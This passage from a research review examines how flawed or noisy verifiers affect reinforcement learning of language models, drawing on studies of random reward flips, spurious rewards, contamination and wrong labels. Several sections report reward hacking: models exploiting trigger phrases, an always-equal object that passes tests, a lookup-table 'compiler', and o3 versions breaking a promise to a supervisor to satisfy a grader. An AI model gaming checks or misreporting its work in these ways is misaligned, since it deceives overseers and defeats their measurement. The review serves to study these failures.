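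These rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. One judge with no reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, whereas in training the answers change as the model learns.

### Do models really tolerate random flips?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most reassuring experiment in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Even with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

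Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama and Qwen to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. If so, the Qwen result partly reflects how much that model already knew and how little it needed from the rewards.

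The pattern of random errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Reversing the results for a whole group of answers at once had little effect at moderate rates. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score of 89.0%, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% reversed, the loss was about 2 points.

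Flipping the results for individual answers did more damage. Flipping only 10% of them lowered the best scores of two models by three to five points, though Plesner and colleagues ran most of these settings only once or twice. Lv and colleagues had expected such errors to do less damage. They argued that if only some of the correct answers to a question lose their reward, the model learns more slowly but ends up performing about as well.

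The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the damage. When a whole group is reversed, every advantage changes sign, so on average the update keeps 1 − 2η of its size. If the model always gets a problem right, all eight rewards are equal whether or not the group is reversed, so the problem has no effect on the model. But if each reward has a separate 10% chance of flipping, at least one of the eight flips 57% of the time. When exactly one flips, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.6, which is much larger in size than a typical advantage. These updates cancel out over many problems, but until then they add a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average, so their runs would not have had this problem in the same form.

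Random flips can lower accuracy in other setups too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 90.0% when the tests were run, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were incorrect. These were single runs, and the judges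 differed in several ways, but random noise would not normally make the rewards rise while the true score fell.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into a verifier to see how they affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They then added rules that each made the verifier wrong in one particular way, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. They trained two models for 500 steps under each rule and tested them on 500 new sums.

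| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
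| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative, as Qwen did when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. It learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

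When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", training plateaued. The model learned to begin with the word and then solve the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer earned a reward of 1, which left little signal for further improvement. The model finished with 64.3% of sums right, but much of the gain may have come from more predictable answers rather than better arithmetic. Untrained Qwen got 20.6% right at the randomness setting used in training and 53.3% at a lower setting.

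Accepting "python" caused a collapse because the word tended to accompany Python-like code. The model started writing such code for the sum and, because it couldn't run the code, made up the output. Every such answer earned full reward, so training made these answers more common until almost none were correct.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score a model's answers with a perfect verifier, calculate each answer's true advantage, and average it over the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so each correct answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If 60% of the answers containing the trigger phrase are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. If only 40% are correct, it is −0.2.

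They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used the phrase before training. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Share of answers correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
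| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct answers spread along with those answers and caused a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Phrases that tend to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common. For example, with "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. When such phrases were rare, they usually disappeared, probably because correct answers also earned full reward and spread faster.

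The verifier's error rate at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. Before training, the rule that accepted "reason step by" would have accepted at most about 16% of wrong answers, so J was roughly 0.85, yet accuracy fell to 2%. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a lower J, 0.5, but accuracy reached 87.4%. J stays the same throughout training when errors are random, but with a trigger, the false positive rate rises as the model uses the trigger more, and J falls towards zero.

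Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. At first it accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. The one-sided rule seems to have taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

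A trigger also has to earn false rewards reliably to ruin training. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, which was below the group's average once more than half of the answers in the group were earning rewards.

Some models never produce a trigger during training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model, for example, never wrote "python", so the rule did not harm it. Size alone does not protect a model, since a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller ones.

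### Do models exploit realistic verifiers?

Models also find triggers that nobody planted, unlike those in Egashira and colleagues' work. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept any answer beginning with a stock reasoning phrase. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

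*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler case in which the true reward could be calculated exactly. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request. A full score required citing the features that determined the decision and no others. One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this verifier gave the model an average score of 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three mattered.

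Another of their verifiers checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, and the model could already get the decision right. All answers in a group usually earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. For comparison, training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

Arunkumar and colleagues could tell before training which verifiers would harm it by measuring how often each one scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were generally too high or too low. A simple error rate was not enough to identify them. Misranking did two to three times as much damage when the scores were too high. However, the size of the damage varied between repeat experiments, and the method requires examples whose true score is known.

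Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers generally cannot tell which accepted answers are wrong from what they can observe during RLVR. A rising reward looks the same whether the model is getting better at the task or at triggering false positives.

### When faulty tests do little harm

Weak tests for code make systematic errors, since they accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training and preregistered the main analysis (fixed it before collecting the data). The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed these tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter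 model.

Training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the weak tests than with the stronger ones. When both groups of models were scored on new tasks with the stronger tests, those trained on weak tests were only 0.2 points behind. The 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the loss Zhang had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and judged 48% to be faulty. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that did so failed the stronger ones, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stronger tests.

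Even so, the share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, or when Zhang continued training to 800. The untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistakes. The share probably did not grow because no single kind of mistake could get past the weak tests across tasks. Rewarding a program that mishandles an empty list on one task does not help the model get a rounding error past the tests on another. Even on the task with the most persistent fault, all 55 faulty programs that earned a reward were different.

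A simple check before training predicted which tasks would be prone to false rewards. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. On tasks with such programs, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. The pattern also held for two other small models, one of them from the Llama family.

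This is good evidence that some persistent errors are nearly harmless, but only for small models and short training. Accuracy on new tasks rose by about two points in either version, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. A stronger model trained for longer might find a trick that works across many tasks, such as recognizing which inputs the tests tend to use.

### How far the evidence reaches

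Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and find that the damage depends more on whether a model can find and reproduce an error than on how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that a model cannot trigger either do little harm, like Zhang's weak tests, or gradually lower accuracy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows this gradual decline in models trained with wrong answer keys.

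This explains several apparent contradictions between studies, but it is less useful for prediction. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. When researchers plant the triggers, they can measure in advance how often the model produces them. With real verifiers, they have mostly learned that an error was exploitable by watching a model exploit it, so the claim that exploitable errors lead to serious damage is partly true by definition.

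The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. No study had yet used faulty verifiers to train models as agents on long tasks. The studies' methods differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size.

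The reliance on Qwen could make checker errors look either less or more harmful than they are for other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. But in another experiment, models first learned from examples that included some cheating and were then able to overwrite the tests that scored them. Two Qwen models took up the cheating and their true performance collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

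## Can a model improve on wrong or random rewards?

If J is zero, a verifier's rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so a model should learn nothing from them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and rewarded each answer at random, in effect by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Several other rewards also raised accuracy nearly as much as correct ones did.

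| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must have come from something already in the model, the training method, or the way the test measured it.

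### A low starting point and a useful habit

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that before training, Qwen was much less accurate when they wrapped each question in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below the official or standardized ones. In some cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better test set-up. But they compared published figures from different set-ups, and a better one might have raised the trained models' scores too.

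Shao and colleagues also found that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, or nearly half the gain.

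The model did not need rewards to make this shift. When Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15 points with no training. Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also helped Qwen2.5-Math, whereas accepting such answers had ruined the arithmetic models that Egashira and colleagues trained. The word tended to appear in correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math but in wrong answers from the arithmetic models.

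Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding answers for their format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before.

### Does clipping strengthen existing habits?

With random rewards, an answer's advantage averages zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the model wrote the answer.

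Once a token's probability rises past the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down, so the average effect is downward. Below the lower limit, the average effect is upward. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60% and can cross either. But a token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, this would make the model's most likely choices even more likely.

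Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for this. Under random rewards, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the expected reward more faithfully than GRPO does. With GRPO, accuracy rose in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random seed, the number that determines a run's random draws. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

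Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) reject clipping as the explanation. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because steady pushes add up over many updates while random ones partly cancel. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of a random one would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates.

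Chen and colleagues' training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable gain in their main runs without clipping, but with other seeds accuracy rose or fell by chance. Clipping may make a gain more likely, but accuracy can also rise without it.

### Did the model remember the test?

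Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 by giving the model only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, often when the part it was given didn't include the question. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

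The gains from random rewards also shrink on newer tests. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each competition has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

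To rule out memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each with a long expression of random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems at a time, needing either five or ten steps, and kept 300 for testing. Exact answers were too rare to reward, so they gave partial credit for close ones. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward was

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

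Correct rewards steadily improved the model until its typical answer scored higher than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Llama did not benefit from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this conclusion, but the problems they used were of a different kind from those in MATH-500, as well as being new to the model. Writing Python without running it may help Qwen set out a word problem but do little for a long sum. If so, random rewards could fail to improve Qwen's performance on the new problems even if it had never seen MATH-500.

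Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen for signs that it had memorized answers. As they trained it on wrong answers, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, while the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The team traced Qwen's recall of answers largely to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower its accuracy on contaminated tests by adjusting neurons there. However, they counted every problem that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes their conclusion that it was recalling answers.

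Some developers now use random rewards to test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a run in which random rewards produced no gain, and cites this as a sign that the developers had removed test problems from the training data. But a model might fail to improve for other reasons, and a gain would not prove contamination.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues argue that whether a model can improve on random rewards depends on how often it is already right. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With perfect rewards, the correct answers together receive n(G − n)/G more than they would if every answer received the group's average. Chen and colleagues use "damage" for the amount of this extra reward that random rewards remove. The average damage is also n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

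The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. The average damage equals the whole lead, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models had not. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as the 7-billion-parameter version, though it had probably seen the test too. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce a large gain. It could still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base model and the stronger model it learned from.

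In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing OLMo-2 on newly generated mathematics questions. They compared a version from the end of main pretraining with one trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture richer in high-quality and task-focused text. Both versions then learned from identical answers and random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

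| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more in both cases, so neither answer quality nor lucky rewards can explain the difference. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

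The later version's best run with the earlier version's answers rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run by its test score also requires the correct answers. Random rewards can push a model towards abilities it already has, but not reliably.

*Mirage or Method?* also concludes that such effects depend on whether the model can already solve the task within several attempts. Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain gains on new problems. It is still unclear how much each cause contributed. To separate them more cleanly, researchers could pretrain the same model with and without the MATH-500 problems, then train both versions on random rewards.

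### Checking the wrong answers

A simpler explanation for part of the gain from wrong answers is that some of them were correct. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had not recognized a correct answer written in a different form.

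Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second model to compare the supposedly wrong labels with those lists. They removed 16.4% of the labels as correct or doubtful, which left 12,769 problems. If only 16.4% of the labels were actually correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so the filter may have missed some. But when Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the second model's judgements by hand, they found no mistakes.

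When retrained on the remaining wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, another competition. Rewarding any answer in the requested format worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers. These results give no evidence that the wrong answers taught the model to reason.

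The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than the untrained one when each had one attempt at a problem. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Training had made it more likely to give its usual answer but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang found that accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data even when only 10% of the training answers were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. The model's responses also got shorter, averaging 1,343 tokens on AIME problems after training on clean data and 932 after training on wrong answers alone. With half the answers wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more resistant to noise still left the model 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than training on clean data did.

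This check weakens the claim that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. It does not explain the gain from random rewards, because those rewards never used the mislabelled answers.

### Errors that people made

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors, using the dataset BIRD. It contains questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. In training, a model earned a reward if its query returned the same result as the recorded query. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 examples and had one person propose corrections and another verify them. They corrected the query or question in 372 examples (62%).

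Training five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the corrected examples instead of the original ones raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test set had been corrected independently, so the gain does not simply come from models agreeing with the same faulty records.

This is some of the most direct evidence that correcting rewards can matter even for very large models, because each comparison kept the model and the number of examples the same. But each model trained on only 600 examples and went through them ten times, so the same errors recurred on every pass. Zhu and Kang did not test whether several thousand uncorrected examples would have worked as well as 600 corrected ones.

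### Can the model reach the wrong answer?

The damage a wrong label does depends on whether the model ever gives that label as its answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the answer key lists 7,431. If none of the model's eight answers is 7,431, all eight earn zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Now suppose the key lists 14, a common mistake. If two answers are 12, three are 14 and three are something else, each 14 gets an advantage of about +1.3 and every other answer, including 12, gets about −0.8, so training makes the mistake more common.

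In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability. The important difference is how often the model writes a given answer. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and one with a 50% chance appears almost every time.

The labels in Zhu and Kang's main experiment were almost certain to be active, because Qwen itself had produced them. The model received 149% more reward from them than from correct answers, which shows that it found them easily.

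Inactive labels also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some answers with text the model was unlikely to write. Average accuracy on six tests was 44.5% with 10% of the labels replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. The model scored 24.8% before this training.

Labels that a model rarely produces may make it less accurate, rather than only wasting problems. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that a rare match gets a very large advantage (+3.9 if one answer in 16 matches), so training strongly reinforces whatever produced the lucky guess.

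A model's own answers can sometimes be used to correct its training labels. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with correct and incorrect labels, presumably because skills learned from the correct ones carried over, and that it fell behind on the mislabelled problems only later. They replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had been the most common in most earlier rounds. With half the labels inactive, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across all noise levels, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. The method depends on the model's common answers becoming correct, so it could entrench a mistake that the model makes consistently.

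### Why random flips do less harm

These results are compatible with the finding by Lv and colleagues that Qwen tolerated random reversals of the reward on 40% of questions. Random reversals at that rate still favour the correct answer on average, whereas a wrong answer key gives 0 to the correct answer and 1 to one particular mistake on every attempt. Zhu and Kang similarly object that random reversals are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which always score the same answer the same way.

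Wrong answer keys on some questions need not ruin a model, because it can still learn general skills from the others. The two papers' results at moderate noise levels are also closer than their conclusions suggest. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 with half the answers wrong. The experiments used different models and settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but part of the dispute is over whether training counts as robust to noise if the model loses three or four points.

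## Does more compute make a flawed reward more harmful?

Developers can spend extra compute on a larger model, longer training, a larger reward model or judge, or more attempts at each question once the model is in use. These have different effects when the reward is flawed. A larger model may find an exploit that a smaller one would miss, but it may also do the task properly more often and so gain less from exploits.

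### Larger models

The best-known evidence that larger networks do worse under a flawed reward comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They designed nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks on each flawed reward, varying the number of parameters at least a hundredfold, and then scored the networks on the true reward. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

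In one traffic simulation, a network controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy reward favoured a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept up their speed. This raised the average speed, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car was stuck. This was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. A high correlation between the two rewards did not prevent such failures either, since the two were positively correlated in most of the simulations where the true reward fell.

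Still, the true reward did not fall for four of the nine flawed rewards, and whether one of the five falls was harmful depends on what counts as harm. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, so it fell when larger networks used more insulin, even though they reduced the patient's health risk. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

Driving properly in the motorway simulation could not earn the highest proxy reward, but a correct program passes every software test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and models with more general knowledge had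 a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores.

Some of the gap is probably ordinary error, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but an agent that tried to write a real compiler and made mistakes could have the same gap. The result therefore shows that stronger models write better programs under the same tests, but not how much less often they cheat. The gap was also wider on larger programs, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, so the advantage of stronger models may shrink as developers give them longer tasks.

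Few studies train several sizes of language model on the same flawed reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. They measured how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit a model had just begun to earn for a criterion. This share started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had likewise found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more. But each study covered only about a fivefold range of sizes, so they could have missed thresholds like those that Pan and colleagues found.

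### Longer training

The evidence that longer training does harm is stronger. In one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, where the proxy reward penalized jerky movement too lightly, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate weaknesses. One weakness let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to anything it was compared with, including the right answer. The model's pass rate on the weak tests climbed to 86%. On the complete tests, its pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, so stopping at the peak would have produced a far better model with less compute. In one series of examples, the model treated the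 trick as a valid solution at step 40. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

Models may start cheating when they stop improving at the intended task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others. However, the cheating could instead have caused the improvement to stop.

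Longer training does not always make exploitation worse. With Zhang's weak Python tests, the share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests why exploitation grows in some cases and not others. It finds that hacking rises with the number of problems on which the same wrong answer earns a reward. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one can make it more likely on others. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. The object that equals anything works on every problem, whereas Zhang's weak tests mostly let through a different mistake on each one.

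The number of training steps also doesn't reliably predict when exploitation will take over. *SimHack* (2026) reports that cheating can take longer to dominate in a model that cheated more often before training. For the same starting model, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

Longer training may also make a model's behaviour depend more on what it expects to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other's described a grader that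 rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

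The late version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely, and a second test of honesty gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, although the increase was small or uncertain on some.

These results can't show what the flaws in the rewards caused, because they come from one training run with no comparison run that used better rewards. Højmark and colleagues have more direct evidence from two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The models had to choose between two ways of writing loops. Believing that the grader preferred one way shifted the original gpt-oss-120b towards it by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the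 original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with its sibling R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale.

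### Can a compute curve reveal the ceiling?

If training on a flawed reward levels off, a team needs to know whether more compute would help. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how performance rises with compute. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

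Here C is the compute used so far, R is the share of attempts at new problems that pass, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times M and 99% at about ten times M. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

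| Choice | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, or more problems in each update | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Generating new answers without waiting for each update to finish | Much faster, similar ceiling |
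| Different ways of rescaling the advantages | Little difference |

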